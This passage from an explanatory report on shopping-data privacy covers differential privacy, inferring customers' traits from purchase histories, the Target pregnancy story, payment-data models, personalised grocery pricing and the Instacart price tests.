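The publisher chooses ε, and a smaller value gives stronger protection.

Suppose a supermarket reports how many of a village's 40 cardholders bought a pregnancy test in March. The true number is 3 if Ruth bought one and 2 if she didn't. A neighbour who knows about the other 39 could tell from the exact figure whether Ruth bought one. The supermarket therefore adds a random number from a *Laplace distribution*, in which values further from zero are increasingly rare. For a count that one person can change by at most 1, the average size of the noise must be 1/ε.

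With ε at 1, the supermarket might publish 4. That result is e, or about 2.7, times as likely if the true number is 3 as it is if the true number is 2. If the neighbour previously thought there was a 50% chance that Ruth had bought a test, the chance rises to 2.7/3.7, or about 73%. No published figure can raise it further. Li and colleagues say that ε ranges from 0.1 to 4.6 in practice, which covers very different levels of protection:

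| ε | Average error in the count | Highest that a 50% suspicion can rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 52% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 88% |
| 4.6 | 0.2 | 99% |

Differential privacy suits figures about large groups better than figures about small ones, such as villages, because an average error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 30,000 but makes a count of 3 useless.

Each answer reveals a little more about the shoppers. If the supermarket answers ten questions about the same people with ε at 1 each time, the combined limit is an ε of 10, which allows almost complete certainty. The supermarket has to set a total budget for ε and stop answering questions when it runs out.

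Shopping data also need more noise than a simple count, because one customer can appear many times. If the supermarket publishes the number of packs of cat food sold and Ruth might have bought 50, hiding all her purchases takes 50 times as much noise as hiding one. Some publishers protect each purchase instead of each person. This hides whether she bought a particular pack, but could still reveal that she buys cat food every week.

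### Answering questions instead of sharing files

Creţu and colleagues recommend query systems as one way to use such data safely. In these systems, the retailer keeps the histories on its own computers. A researcher asks, for example, how spending on ready meals changed among people who began buying gluten-free bread, and receives only the answer. Because the researcher never sees the records, the codes can stay the same for years. A file whose codes changed every week would make this kind of study impossible.

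Query systems also need protection, because a researcher could subtract one total from another to isolate a single customer. Adding noise to the answers and setting a privacy budget limit such attacks, and the retailer can also check who is asking and log their queries. None of these measures protects customers from the retailer, which still holds all the original data.

Two companies can use *secure multi-party computation* to calculate a result from their combined records without showing each other the underlying data. For example, a bank and a supermarket could work out how much their shared customers spend elsewhere. The result may still need noise if it describes only a few people.

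### Synthetic purchase records

Some analysts need individual records, for example to test software or model how people choose brands. A company can give them synthetic records, which a program generates to resemble the real ones as a group. These can still expose a real shopper, because a program that fits the real data too closely may reproduce someone's unusual purchase history. Differential privacy can limit that risk.

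In *On Releasing Anonymized Microdata with Differential Privacy*, Terada, Yamaguchi and Hongo make a table that counts the people with each possible combination of values. They add Laplace noise to every cell, find the closest table that contains only whole, non-negative numbers and has the right total, and turn it back into individual records. On artificial data that imitated sales histories, with many rarely bought products, this preserved the original patterns better than earlier methods.

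The table grows very quickly as the data become more detailed. Recording whether each customer bought each of 20 products requires 1,048,576 cells, one for each possible combination. With ε at 1, the noise, once rounded, would add at least one imaginary shopper to about 30% of the empty cells. If most cells were empty, that would create more than 300,000 false combinations. The correction step can remove many of them, but no table could hold every possible combination of the roughly 50,000 products in Instacart's file.

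Li and colleagues used their snack data to test a different method, which uses noise to generate synthetic brand choices, with ε set to 2. The estimated effects of price and promotions were off by an average of 12.7%, compared with 6.5% for their own method. Market shares were off by 21.6%, compared with 0.9%. They acknowledge that the methods provide different kinds of protection, so the comparison doesn't show which is better at the same level of privacy. The dataset was also small, at 6,117 shopping trips, and noise distorts larger datasets less.

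They also describe earlier research that used synthetic data to protect shops rather than shoppers, by hiding which shops had supplied sales figures. One team used a statistical model. Another later got a better balance of privacy and accuracy from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network generates fake records and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

### What shoppers can do

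A **false name** helps when someone sees only the customer list. A thief who steals the list finds the name Jane Brown and an email address that Ruth uses nowhere else. The false name doesn't protect her from an attacker who starts from her purchases, or stop the retailer from guessing her diet.

A shared card makes a shopper's habits harder to recognise. Suppose half of Ruth's known purchases are bread and half are pet food, and her flatmate buys just as much, all of it wine. Their joint record is a quarter bread, a quarter pet food and half wine. By the entropy measure used in the Instacart experiment, with equal weights, that record is about 0.31 bits from Ruth's known purchases. A stranger's record only 0.2 bits away would be a closer match.

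Sharing a card disguises Ruth's habits only if the attacker's information comes from before she and her flatmate began sharing. If the old receipts also mix both people's shopping, the mixture becomes a recognisable habit. Sharing also gives little protection against matching, because Ruth's cat food is still in the record alongside the flatmate's wine. Her colleague can still use it to find the record and will then see the flatmate's purchases too, though the colleague may not know who bought what.

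Paying cash keeps a purchase out of the bank's records, but the purchase still enters Ruth's loyalty history if she scans her loyalty card. If she doesn't scan it, she loses the discount, and the shop records the basket without her card number. Paying by debit card would give the retailer another way to connect the basket to her.

If a shopper leaves her card unscanned for her most sensitive purchases, those items stay hidden, but the rest of her record is still easy to find. Leaving it unscanned on a random half of her trips would protect her better against a strict search, which requires every known trip to match. If her colleague knows about four trips, the chance that all four are in the record is 1 in 16. A more tolerant search, like the one Narayanan and Shmatikov used on film ratings, gives a record points for each trip that matches. On average it would find two of the four, and in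 the Netflix file two ratings with accurate dates were enough to identify 68% of subscribers.

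## Amazon orders: inferring traits without a name

Even if a supermarket changes Ruth Hale's code every month, an observer may still be able to guess her age or health from one month of purchases. To do this with machine learning, an analyst needs data on shoppers whose purchases and traits are both known. A model learns which purchases go with which traits, then predicts the traits of other shoppers from their purchases.

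Companies have long privately inferred shoppers' traits from their purchases. Alex Berke and colleagues did so openly in *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, using orders that American Amazon customers had agreed to share along with their survey answers.

### From orders to ones and zeros

Berke and colleagues kept the customers who had bought at least 50 different products. This left 4,248 people and about 1.8 million purchases, with a median of 291 per person.

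The orders contained over 900,000 different products, many with only a few buyers. The researchers therefore used Amazon's product categories and kept the 1,619 that at least 50 customers had bought from. They added "men" or "women" to a category when the word was in the product's title, and looked up the genres of books. They represented each customer as a row of 1,619 ones and zeros. A 1 under "ashtray" means the customer bought at least one ashtray. The row omits quantities, dates and prices.

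For each trait, the researchers trained a separate model on 80% of the customers and tested it on the other 20%. They used a support vector machine, a standard method that treats each customer as a point in space and finds the boundary that best separates people with the trait from people without it. Their version allows curved boundaries, so a combination of purchases can affect the prediction more than the same purchases would separately.

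| Trait | AUC |
|---|---|
| Female | 0.91 |
| Male | 0.89 |
| Aged 55 or older | 0.87 |
| Aged 18–34 | 0.81 |
| Aged 35–54 | 0.71 |
| Black | 0.81 |
| White | 0.79 |
| Asian | 0.76 |
| Regular cigarette smoking | 0.73 |
| Regular marijuana use | 0.63 |
| Regular drinking | 0.63 |
| Diabetes | 0.61 |

The "female" model, for example, ranked a random woman above a random man 91% of the time. For comparison, Berke and colleagues cite a 2013 study of what 58,000 Facebook users had "liked". On the same measure, its models scored 93% for gender and 73% for smoking, almost the same as the Amazon models.

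### How shared accounts blur the picture

The paper's summary gives an AUC of over 0.8 for diabetes, but that figure applies only to customers who live alone and don't share their Amazon account. The AUC for the whole sample was 0.61.

Sharing a home or an account can make the results less reliable. The survey asked whether the customer, anyone in the household or anyone sharing the account had diabetes. If Ruth's flatmate had diabetes, Ruth would count as a "yes" even if the flatmate bought nothing through her account. A shared account also mixes two people's purchases. A couple's orders might include both beard oil and tampons, which makes it harder to tell the respondent's sex.

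To reduce this problem, the researchers took the models they had trained on everyone and scored the test customers in two separate groups.

| Trait | Lives alone, unshared account | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Diabetes | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Cigarette smoking | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Marijuana use | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Black | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The results for sex fit the explanation well, but those for marijuana and race do not, because the models did slightly worse at predicting these two traits for people living alone.

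The diabetes figure is also based on very few people. Only 898 customers lived alone and didn't share their account, and 61 of them reported diabetes. About a fifth of those, or 12 people, would have been in the test group. A standard formula for the uncertainty of an AUC gives a 95% range of roughly 0.67 to 0.97. The model probably works better on people living alone, but 12 cases are too few to tell how much better.

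A shared loyalty card should make inferences about individuals less reliable in the same way. It protects the household less, because test strips in the record still suggest that somebody at home has diabetes.

### Telling purchases and accidental ones

Berke and colleagues trained a second kind of model, logistic regression, to find out which purchases mattered most. It assigns each category a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the categories a customer bought from. Each weight can be converted into an *odds ratio*, the factor by which buying from that category multiplies the odds of having the trait. If the chance of having the trait is p, the odds are p / (1 − p).

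| Category | Trait | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling papers | Marijuana use | 34.2 |
| Ashtrays | Cigarette smoking | 18.2 |
| Hair extensions | Black | 9.1 |
| Shower caps | Diabetes | 8.5 |
| Containers for used needles | Diabetes | 7.5 |
| Pickles | White | 5.6 |
| Prescription glasses | Aged 55 or older | 5.1 |
| Women's nail polish | Male | 4.6 |
| Tampons | Aged 55 or older | 0.23 |

In the sample, 516 people answered yes to the diabetes question and 3,720 answered no, so the odds were 516/3,720, or 0.14. For an otherwise average customer, buying a needle container multiplies these odds by 7.45, giving odds of 1.03, or a chance of about 51%. By the same calculation, buying rolling papers raises the chance of marijuana use in the household from 22% to about 90%.

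Some purchases, such as rolling papers, are obvious clues even without machine learning, but relying on one such clue misses most people with the trait. A product category needed at least 50 buyers to be included. If needle containers had only 50, a rule that flagged those buyers would miss at least 90% of the 516 customers who reported diabetes. A model can also score customers without such a purchase by combining weaker clues.

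Some of those weaker clues are probably coincidences. Women's nail polish is an unlikely sign of a male customer, and shower caps have a higher ratio for diabetes than needle containers do. The researchers estimated 1,619 weights from about 3,400 people, roughly two per weight, so some categories would look important by chance.

Other purchases may be indirect clues. Clothes pegs are among the ten strongest signs both of diabetes and of being 55 or older. Diabetes is more common among older people, so the model may partly be detecting age. Comparing it with a model given only each customer's age would show how much the purchases add to the prediction.

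### More data or a better model

Berke and colleagues also measured how the results changed when the support vector machine had fewer categories. They repeatedly picked a random share of the categories and retrained the model on those alone. The last row of the table gives logistic regression results for comparison.

| Categories used | Female | Aged 55 or older | Smoking | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
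| 1% | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 15% | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 100%, logistic regression | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

Adding the second half of the categories barely improved predictions of sex, but the AUC for diabetes was still rising when all the categories had been included. This suggests that a company with data on more of people's shopping could predict diabetes better.

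The kind of category matters too. The researchers started with books, then added other products in the order of Amazon's acquisitions. Books alone gave an AUC of 0.63 for women. Adding shoes raised it to 0.78, products with "Whole Foods" in the title to 0.82, and everything else to 0.91. For diabetes, books and shoes together were no better than guessing. A supermarket sells a narrower range than Amazon, but it sees what food its customers buy and often what medicines.

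The paper describes the results of logistic regression as similar to those of the support vector machine, and the gap was between 0.01 and 0.08 for all 12 traits. For most traits, that gap is small compared with the difference between either model and guessing. But choosing the better of these two simple models helped as much as including a much wider range of products. For women, logistic regression with every product category did about as well as the support vector machine with 15% of them. For diabetes, it did about as well as the support vector machine with half.

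Neither comparison shows whether training on more customers would improve the predictions. The researchers varied the number of categories but not the number of customers, and a large retailer could train on thousands of times as many.

### Why a high AUC is not certainty

An AUC measures how well a model ranks people by how likely they are to have a trait. It doesn't give the chance that a particular person has the trait, which also depends on how common the trait is.

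Suppose a retailer has 1,000 customers and 12% of them have diabetes, about the share who reported it in the Amazon survey. Suppose also that a model correctly classifies 80% of the customers with diabetes and 70% of those without it.

1. Of the 120 customers with diabetes, the model flags 96.
2. Of the 880 without it, the model wrongly flags 30%, or 264.
3. The model flags 360 people in total, and 96 of them have diabetes, or about 27%.

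Nearly three in four flagged customers don't have the illness, although the model is fairly good. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of the same width, its AUC is about 0.83, close to the figure for Amazon customers living alone. Under the same assumption, the results for other cases are:

| Model and customers | Share with diabetes | Flagged per 1,000 | Correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
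| AUC 0.83, catches 80% | 12% | 360 | 27% |
| AUC 0.83, catches 80%, customers living alone | 6.8% | 334 | 16% |
| AUC 0.61, catches 80% | 12% | 686 | 14% |
| AUC 0.83, strict threshold, catches 17% | 12% | 29 | 70% |

Diabetes was less common among the customers living alone, partly because the survey question covered only one person. The model ranks people best in this group, but most of its positive results there would be wrong because so few of these customers have diabetes. At an AUC of 0.61, a flag hardly changes the chance that a customer has diabetes.

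The strict threshold in the last row makes the list more reliable but leaves out most of the people with the illness. Ruth can't know whether she would be on the list.

Whether 27% is useful depends on what the retailer does with it. It is more than twice the average rate, so it could make a mailing of sugar-free recipes more profitable. The retailer would lose little by sending some to the wrong people, but a wrong guess could cost a customer much more if it affected her insurance quote or the price she paid.

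### The Target pregnancy story

The most famous example of inferring a trait from shopping comes from Target, an American retail chain. *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (New York Times, 2012) describes how Target statistician Andrew Pole tried to identify pregnant customers early enough to win their business before the birth.

Pole started with women who had joined Target's baby registry and given their due dates. Because the company kept each shopper's purchases under a code, he could see how the women's shopping changed during pregnancy. They bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, for example, and stocked up on supplements such as zinc and magnesium in the first 20 weeks. He combined purchases of about 25 products into a pregnancy score, which also let him estimate a shopper's due date. He then scored the regular female shoppers in Target's database and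 produced a list of tens of thousands who were probably pregnant.

Pole also described the project at a conference in 2010, so there is good evidence that it existed. The story that made it famous is much less certain. According to The New York Times, a man complained to a store near Minneapolis that Target had sent his teenage daughter coupons for baby clothes and cribs, and later apologised because she turned out to be pregnant. The source was an unnamed employee who took part in the conversation. Target told the newspaper that almost all of the newspaper's statements were inaccurate, but declined to say which ones.

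Even if the conversation took place, nobody has established that Pole's model prompted the mailing. Piatetsky (2014), in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen’s Pregnancy?*, quotes Eric Siegel, who had invited Pole to the conference and calls the link unsubstantiated. Piatetsky adds that Target's mailings shouldn't have alarmed a father because they deliberately mixed baby products with unrelated ones. But Target began mixing the adverts only after finding that some women reacted badly, and the newspaper doesn't date the change, so the daughter's coupons could have come earlier.

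*Target didn't figure out a teen girl was pregnant* (2020) argues that the story does not prove the model was accurate, although many retellings also treat it as proof. Coupons sent at random would reach some pregnant teenagers too, and one correct case does not show how many pregnant customers the model missed or how many customers it flagged who weren't pregnant. The 87% chance of pregnancy mentioned in the newspaper comes from an employee's example about an invented shopper.

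The statistician Kaiser Fung, whom Piatetsky also quotes, suggests that Target mixed the adverts because many of the booklets would go to women who weren't pregnant. This is plausible, because if 3% of the shoppers were pregnant, a model that identified 80% of them and correctly ruled out 95% of the others would still be wrong about two thirds of the women it flagged.

### Illness in loyalty-card records

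Several earlier studies used data from retailers and loyalty schemes to predict customers' age, sex and similar traits, mostly to improve marketing. Health researchers have begun to ask what the same records reveal about illness. *Overcoming biases of individual level shopping history data in health research* points out that these records cover diet, alcohol, gambling and pain treatment, and that purchases of over-the-counter medicines can be an early sign of disease.

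The hard part is getting reliable training examples, because till records don't include diagnoses. *Data donation of individual shopping data* (Dolan, Goulding and Skatova, 2023) describes a pilot in which volunteers gave researchers their loyalty-card histories and answered health questions, so that the researchers could use a model to look for signs of COVID-19. A retailer could collect similar examples through a customer survey or a pharmacy.

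*Using Shopping Data to Improve the Diagnosis of Ovarian Cancer* used women's answers to an online survey about their shopping instead of card records. Its model, a random forest, combines the votes of many decision trees. Among women who were not in its training data, it classified 70.1% correctly and detected 77.9% of the positive cases. The study calls this exploratory because the sample was small.

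Such a model would be a poor way to identify shoppers with cancer. If the test included equal numbers of women with and without the disease, the model wrongly flagged about 38% of the healthy women. If one shopper in 1,000 had undiagnosed ovarian cancer, only about one in 480 flagged women would have it. The result could still help researchers study how women treat their symptoms before they see a doctor, because that doesn't require diagnosing individuals.

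### Models trained on billions of payments

Since 2025, banks and payment companies have published results from much larger models. Most of these are *foundation models*, which first learn general patterns from huge numbers of payments, for example by predicting a customer's next transaction. The company then adapts the model to a particular task using examples with known answers.

The clearest test of inferring personal traits comes from the Russian bank Sber. In *LATTE*, Fadeev, Mollaev and colleagues (2025) predicted customers' sex and age group from card payments without names. Their simplest method summarised each customer's payments in figures, such as averages and the frequency of each type of purchase, and gave these to a standard model built from decision trees. Their new method also used a neural network to read the sequence of payments and a language model to describe each customer's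 habits in words.

The new method raised the AUC for sex from 0.877 to 0.900 and the share of customers placed in the right age group from 62.9% to 66.5%. The four age groups were equal in size, so guessing would be right 25% of the time (Palagin, 2026, *User-Centric Modeling of Transactional Sequences with Explainable State Space Models*). Simple summaries therefore achieved about nine tenths of the new method's improvement over guessing.

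A more complex model can also do worse. Palagin's best model, which used a recent type of neural network, placed only 38.6% of customers in the right group. The two studies prepared and trained their models differently, so the gap doesn't show that one design is better. An older method that both teams tried scored 64.4% in the Sber study and 32.1% in Palagin's, which shows how much the set-up can matter.

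Other companies have mainly tried to predict what customers will do. Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025), in *Your Spending Needs Attention*, tested a model at the digital bank Nubank, and Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGMA*, tested one at its competitor Revolut. Both teams compared their models with simpler or more specialised ones. The F1 score in the table combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases that the model finds.

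| Study | Prediction | Gain over the earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Braithwaite and colleagues | Failure to repay | AUC up 1.25% |
| Braithwaite and colleagues | Income | F1 up 7.5% |
| Ostroukhov and colleagues | Failure to repay | AUC up 12.4% |
| Ostroukhov and colleagues | Whether a customer will be profitable | AUC up 2.6% |

These are relative gains, so a 1.25% rise would take an AUC of 0.80 to 0.81. The choice of measure also affects how large a gain looks. In predicting failure to repay, the Revolut model improved by 130% on a measure that emphasizes finding rare cases, compared with 12.4% on AUC.

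Revolut trained its model on 24 billion events from 26 million customer records. The paper calls the histories "pseudonymised" but describes all the data as "fully anonymised" a paragraph later. "Pseudonymised" fits better, since training the model requires each person's events to stay linked.

Fraud detection has produced some of the largest gains. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025), from the card network Visa, reports that its model was 111% better than the existing system at detecting abnormal behaviour. *TransactionGPT* (2025) reports a 22% improvement on an anomaly measure. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), from the payment company Ant International, reports that its model cut the overall loss rate by 37.88% in a four-month test on live payments. These figures are weak evidence about attribute inference, because a model can be much better at spotting a stolen card without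 being much better at guessing the owner's age or health.

The payment studies offer some evidence on whether the model or the amount of data matters more. At Nubank, increasing the model's size about fourteenfold raised its gain in AUC from 0.37% to 0.62%. Training on about ten times as many examples then raised the gain to 1.25%. In a smaller test, the bank's hand-made summaries alone did better than the neural network alone, and combining the two did best. Yeh and colleagues found that performance kept improving as they added cardholders, while the benefit of making the model larger levelled off. A company with a reasonable model may therefore gain more from data on additional customers than from a larger model.

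Pre-training could matter most for traits that few customers have disclosed. In one of the Ant International tests, the pre-trained model did better with a quarter of the labelled examples than a copy without pre-training did with all of them. That test also concerned payment risk, but a supermarket could similarly train a model on millions of coded baskets, with no need for diagnoses, and then adapt it using a few thousand customers who had answered a health survey.

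## Loyalty-card histories used to set personal prices

A supermarket's till records show how shoppers respond to prices. When the supermarket sends Ruth Hale a coupon, her loyalty record shows whether she bought the product, and when the shelf price changes, it shows whether she kept buying. From these results, the supermarket can estimate how much of a discount, if any, "Jane Brown" needs to buy a product, and set her offers to match. Setting a price or discount for one customer from data about that customer is called *personalised pricing*.

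### Why a price can follow an unknown shopper

To set personal prices, a retailer needs a code that stays the same between visits, a purchase history filed under that code, and a way to deliver the price, such as a coupon in an app or a discount that appears when the customer scans a card. None of this requires a name, so using a false name or a nameless card does not protect a customer from personal pricing.

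Online shops can use a cookie, a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser, in place of the loyalty-card number. In research summaries, US Federal Trade Commission staff report that several pricing companies stressed the importance of cookies for tracking shoppers whose email address and phone number the companies don't have (FTC, 2025).

An invented example shows how two shoppers using pseudonyms can get different offers. Ruth has registered as "Jane Brown" and another customer as "Sam Field". A loaf of gluten-free bread costs the shop £1.80 and sells for £3.00. In 20 randomly chosen weeks out of 40, the shop sends both accounts a 60p coupon.

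| Account | Weeks bought at £3.00 | Weeks bought at £2.40 | Average weekly profit at £3.00 | Average weekly profit at £2.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Brown | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | £1.08 | £0.57 |
| Sam Field | 4 of 20 | 14 of 20 | £0.24 | £0.42 |
| Both | | | £1.32 | £0.99 |

The profit figures come from a short formula. If qᵢ(p) is the chance that account i buys at price p, and c is what the product costs the shop, the expected profit is

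πᵢ(p) = qᵢ(p) × (p − c)

With one price for everybody, the shop does best at £3.00 and makes £1.32 a week. If it sends the coupon only to Sam, it makes £1.08 + £0.42 = £1.50, or 14% more. Ruth then pays 25% more than Sam for the same loaf.

Shoppers may respond little to discounts for reasons other than a high income. Ruth, for example, may ignore them because she has coeliac disease and can't switch to ordinary bread. In that case she pays more because of her illness, although the shop has never tried to predict it.

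The shop can also charge Ruth more without adding a surcharge. If it raises the shelf price to £3.30 and Sam's coupon to 90p, Sam still pays £2.40 and Ruth pays 30p more than before.

Machine learning isn't necessary in this example, because the shop can count the weeks. Real shops rarely have 40 weeks of trials for each customer and product. A model can estimate the missing responses from those of similar customers, or estimate Ruth's response to a bread discount from her responses to pasta discounts. If the estimates are poor, the shop can earn less than it would by sending everyone the same coupon.

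Changing the code gives some protection here. If Ruth opens a new account that the retailer can't link to the old one, the new account has no record of her ignoring coupons, and the retailer may send her offers meant to win new customers. She could also train the system to send her coupons by buying bread only when she has one, if she can do without bread in the other weeks.

### Modelled prices at an American supermarket

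In a manuscript dated 11 October 2026, the economists Isis Durrmeyer, Jean-François Fournel and Mario Samano estimated what a real supermarket could gain from personalized pricing. They used the 2018 records of 20,748 loyalty-card holders at one US supermarket and covered 24 product categories, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *Personalized grocery prices could help most shoppers while costing others more*.

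The economists simulated personal prices from the supermarket's transactions, but the supermarket did not charge these customers those prices. Such a simulation uses a demand model to estimate how each customer's purchases would change at prices the customer may never have seen. It then calculates the most profitable price for each customer and compares the results with those from a uniform price. Errors in the estimated responses carry through to the prices, the profit and the effect on shoppers.

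Personal prices based on one year of purchase histories raised modelled profit across the 24 categories by 7.1% compared with uniform prices. That figure measures the value of the histories and the model together. A simple rule, such as sending a coupon to anyone who hasn't bought the product for a month, might produce part of the gain.

In the simulation, 84.1% of customers were better off, but consumers as a group lost. Economists measure this by *consumer surplus*, the difference between the most a buyer would pay and the price. If Ruth would pay up to £5 for a loaf and gets it for £3, her surplus is £2, and a price rise to £4 would halve it.

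Personal prices can leave shoppers worse off as a group even when most of them gain, because the gains may be small and the losses large. Suppose ten shoppers each buy one pack of coffee a week at £3.00. The shop then charges eight of them £2.80 and the other two £4.00, and all ten keep buying. The eight save 20p each, or £1.60 in total, while the two pay £1 more each, or £2.00 in total, so the group is 40p a week worse off.

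In the simulation, about 17,400 customers gained and at most 3,300 lost. For the total to fall, the average loss among those 3,300 must have been more than 5.3 times the average gain among those who gained (84.1 divided by 15.9). A retailer could truthfully advertise that personal prices help five shoppers in six, but that figure would not show the overall effect.

In an earlier study outside groceries, *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2017), Dube and Misra also estimate that most consumers, over 60%, would pay less under personalised prices. Total consumer surplus did not consistently rise or fall as the company's data became more detailed, so they conclude that restricting a company's data does not necessarily help consumers. For example, a retailer with coarse data might put Sam in the same group as Ruth and send neither of them a coupon.

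### Would competition protect shoppers?

Nordqvist points out that the supermarket simulation doesn't model competition between supermarkets. In reality, Ruth might shop elsewhere if she learned that Sam was paying less.

The technology trade association CCIA argues that competition can make targeted pricing benefit shoppers. It cites several economic models. In a 1995 model by Shaffer and Zhang, two companies send discounts to each other's customers. Each would lose out by stopping while the other continues, so both give larger discounts and shoppers benefit. In Corts's 1998 work, targeting can set off a price war that lowers prices for every group of customers.

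This is a serious objection to using the simulated losses as a forecast. But Shaffer and Zhang's result requires rivals to be able to target each other's customers, and a supermarket learns mostly about its own customers from loyalty histories. A rival that has never seen Ruth's purchases doesn't know that she would be worth winning over with cheaper gluten-free bread. Competition also helps shoppers less if they have only one supermarket nearby, or only one that stocks their brand.

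Researchers may be able to judge the effect on consumers in real markets without seeing a retailer's pricing model. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026), a theoretical paper, assumes that a company has divided its customers into groups and charged each group the price that brings in the most revenue. It then calculates the largest and smallest changes in consumer surplus consistent with the resulting market data. A range from a loss of £3 million to a loss of £1 million would show that consumers had lost, while a range from a loss of £1 million to a gain of £2 million would leave it unclear whether they had lost or gained.

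### When two shoppers see different prices

A price is personal when it is based on the customer's own record. Two people can also see different prices for the same item by chance or because of group membership.

| Practice | What decides the price | Data about the shopper | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random price test | Chance | None needed | Software shows eggs at $3.99 to some shoppers and $4.79 to others |
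| Group discount | Membership of a group | Enough to show membership | Everyone who scans a loyalty card gets 50p off coffee |
| Individual price or offer | The customer's own record | A history under a lasting code | Sam Field gets a bread coupon and Jane Brown doesn't |

A company can combine these practices by recording each customer's response to a random test under the customer's code and later using the results to choose individual offers, as the shop did with Ruth and Sam. A group can also be so small that its price is almost an individual one. A discount for everyone who has stopped buying one brand of gluten-free flour at Station Road might reach only two people.

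Supermarkets openly make individual offers. The British trade magazine The Grocer quotes a specialist named Jarvis, who recommends mixing "thank and reward" offers, on products the customer already loves, with "stretch" offers, which pay customers to change their behaviour, perhaps by returning sooner or trying a more expensive brand. Jarvis says most of the extra value for the retailer comes from stretch offers. In the bread example, Sam's coupon is a stretch offer, while a coupon for Ruth would be a thank-and-reward offer that costs the shop money.

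There is much less evidence that shops set a separate full price for each customer. Cornerstone Research's *Personalized Pricing* (2025), from an economics consultancy, finds that truly individual pricing is not yet widespread, because companies weigh the possible profit against the risk of customer backlash and regulatory action. Both concerns apply less to coupons, since few customers complain about discounts they don't know others received.

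### What the FTC learned from pricing companies

In July 2024, the FTC ordered eight companies to explain how they help other businesses target prices. The following January, FTC staff published summaries based on documents from six of them: Mastercard, Revionics, Bloomreach, PROS, Accenture and McKinsey. Together, the companies had at least 250 clients, including large regional grocers.

Some tools set prices for whole stores or groups of stores from combined sales data. Others build a profile of each shopper from sources such as browsing, past purchases and loyalty schemes, and attach it to a cookie or an email address. A seller can then use the profile to choose which promotions a person sees, or to put more expensive products at the top of the search results. Reordering the results can make a shopper spend more even when everyone sees the same price for each product.

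One of the staff's examples works like the bread coupons. A pharmacy could leave regular customers out of a promotion on over-the-counter medicines, because they would probably buy the medicines anyway, and send discount codes to occasional buyers who might stop shopping there.

That pharmacy and the other examples are hypothetical. The FTC can publish information from such a study only in a form that protects the companies' trade secrets. The summaries are therefore good evidence of what the tools can do, but they don't show how many grocers use them to set individual prices. Some of the companies objected to the suggestion that their tools set individualised prices.

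The companies' claims about results are also hard to judge. Several said their tools raised clients' revenue by 2–5%, and several claimed increases in profit margins of 1–4%. These figures come from internal documents and marketing material, and include the effects of lower costs and automated pricing as well as targeting. They measure something different from the 7.1% gain in the supermarket simulation, so they can't be used to confirm it.

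The FTC's commissioners voted 3–2 to let staff release the findings, according to the agency's announcement. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, objected that the majority had rushed out a summary of a couple of months' documents just before a change of president. The staff agreed that the work was unfinished and said they had drawn no conclusion about whether anyone had broken the law. The Trump administration later shelved the study, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025).

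### The Instacart price tests

*Same Cart Different Price* provides direct evidence that shoppers see different prices for the same groceries. Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank, worked with the magazine publisher Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union. In September 2025, they asked volunteers to put the same 18 to 20 items from the same shop into their Instacart baskets at the same time and send in screenshots. They ran five tests, at three Safeway shops and two Target shops. Of the 437 people who submitted data, 193 sent files complete enough to use.

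About 74% of the items had more than one price, and for those items the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. One Safeway shop in Washington offered a dozen eggs at five prices between $3.99 and $4.79. The differences partly cancelled out across a basket:

| Shop | Lowest basket total | Highest basket total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
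| Target, North Canton | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |
| Safeway, Washington (first shop) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington (second shop) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |

The investigators estimate that such differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, which is 7% of Instacart's own figure for the family's annual grocery spending. The estimate compares a family that always sees the highest total with one that always sees the lowest. If prices are instead set at random each time, a family will sometimes pay more and sometimes less, so the difference over a year will be much smaller. Each volunteer checked prices only once, so the tests can't show whether the same people kept getting the high prices.

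Instacart replied that it assigned customers to the tests at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. It said that only 10 retail partners ran such tests and that most customers saw the standard price. In Seattle, 62% of shoppers saw the same price for one box of crackers, $4.89, which fits that last claim, but this was also the highest price shown.

The investigators found no statistically meaningful links between the prices and shoppers' age, race, gender, income or use of Instacart. This only partly supports Instacart's account. With an average of about 39 usable submissions per test, they could have missed small differences. Their only measure of Instacart use was how often people used it, and they didn't ask the Safeway shoppers about that, so they could also have missed prices based on someone's past purchases or response to coupons.

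Groundwork Collaborative also found that Instacart had advertised that its pricing experiments could use purchase history, household income and other personal details. Instacart had acquired the technology in 2022 by buying Eversight, whose software it said could raise a grocer's sales by 1–3%. The advertising doesn't show that Instacart used those details in the tests the volunteers saw.

Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not set prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge to cover its own costs, and had been testing how large that charge should be. Safeway did not respond to questions about the tests.

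On 17 December 2025, the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into Instacart's price experiments, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Following Groundwork’s Bombshell Report, FTC Opens Investigation Into Instacart Price Experimentation* (2025). Five days later, Instacart said it was ending the testing programme. Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) describes the programme as a way for retailers to learn what prices customers would accept. In its statement, Instacart promised that two families ordering the same items from the same shop at the same time would see the same prices.

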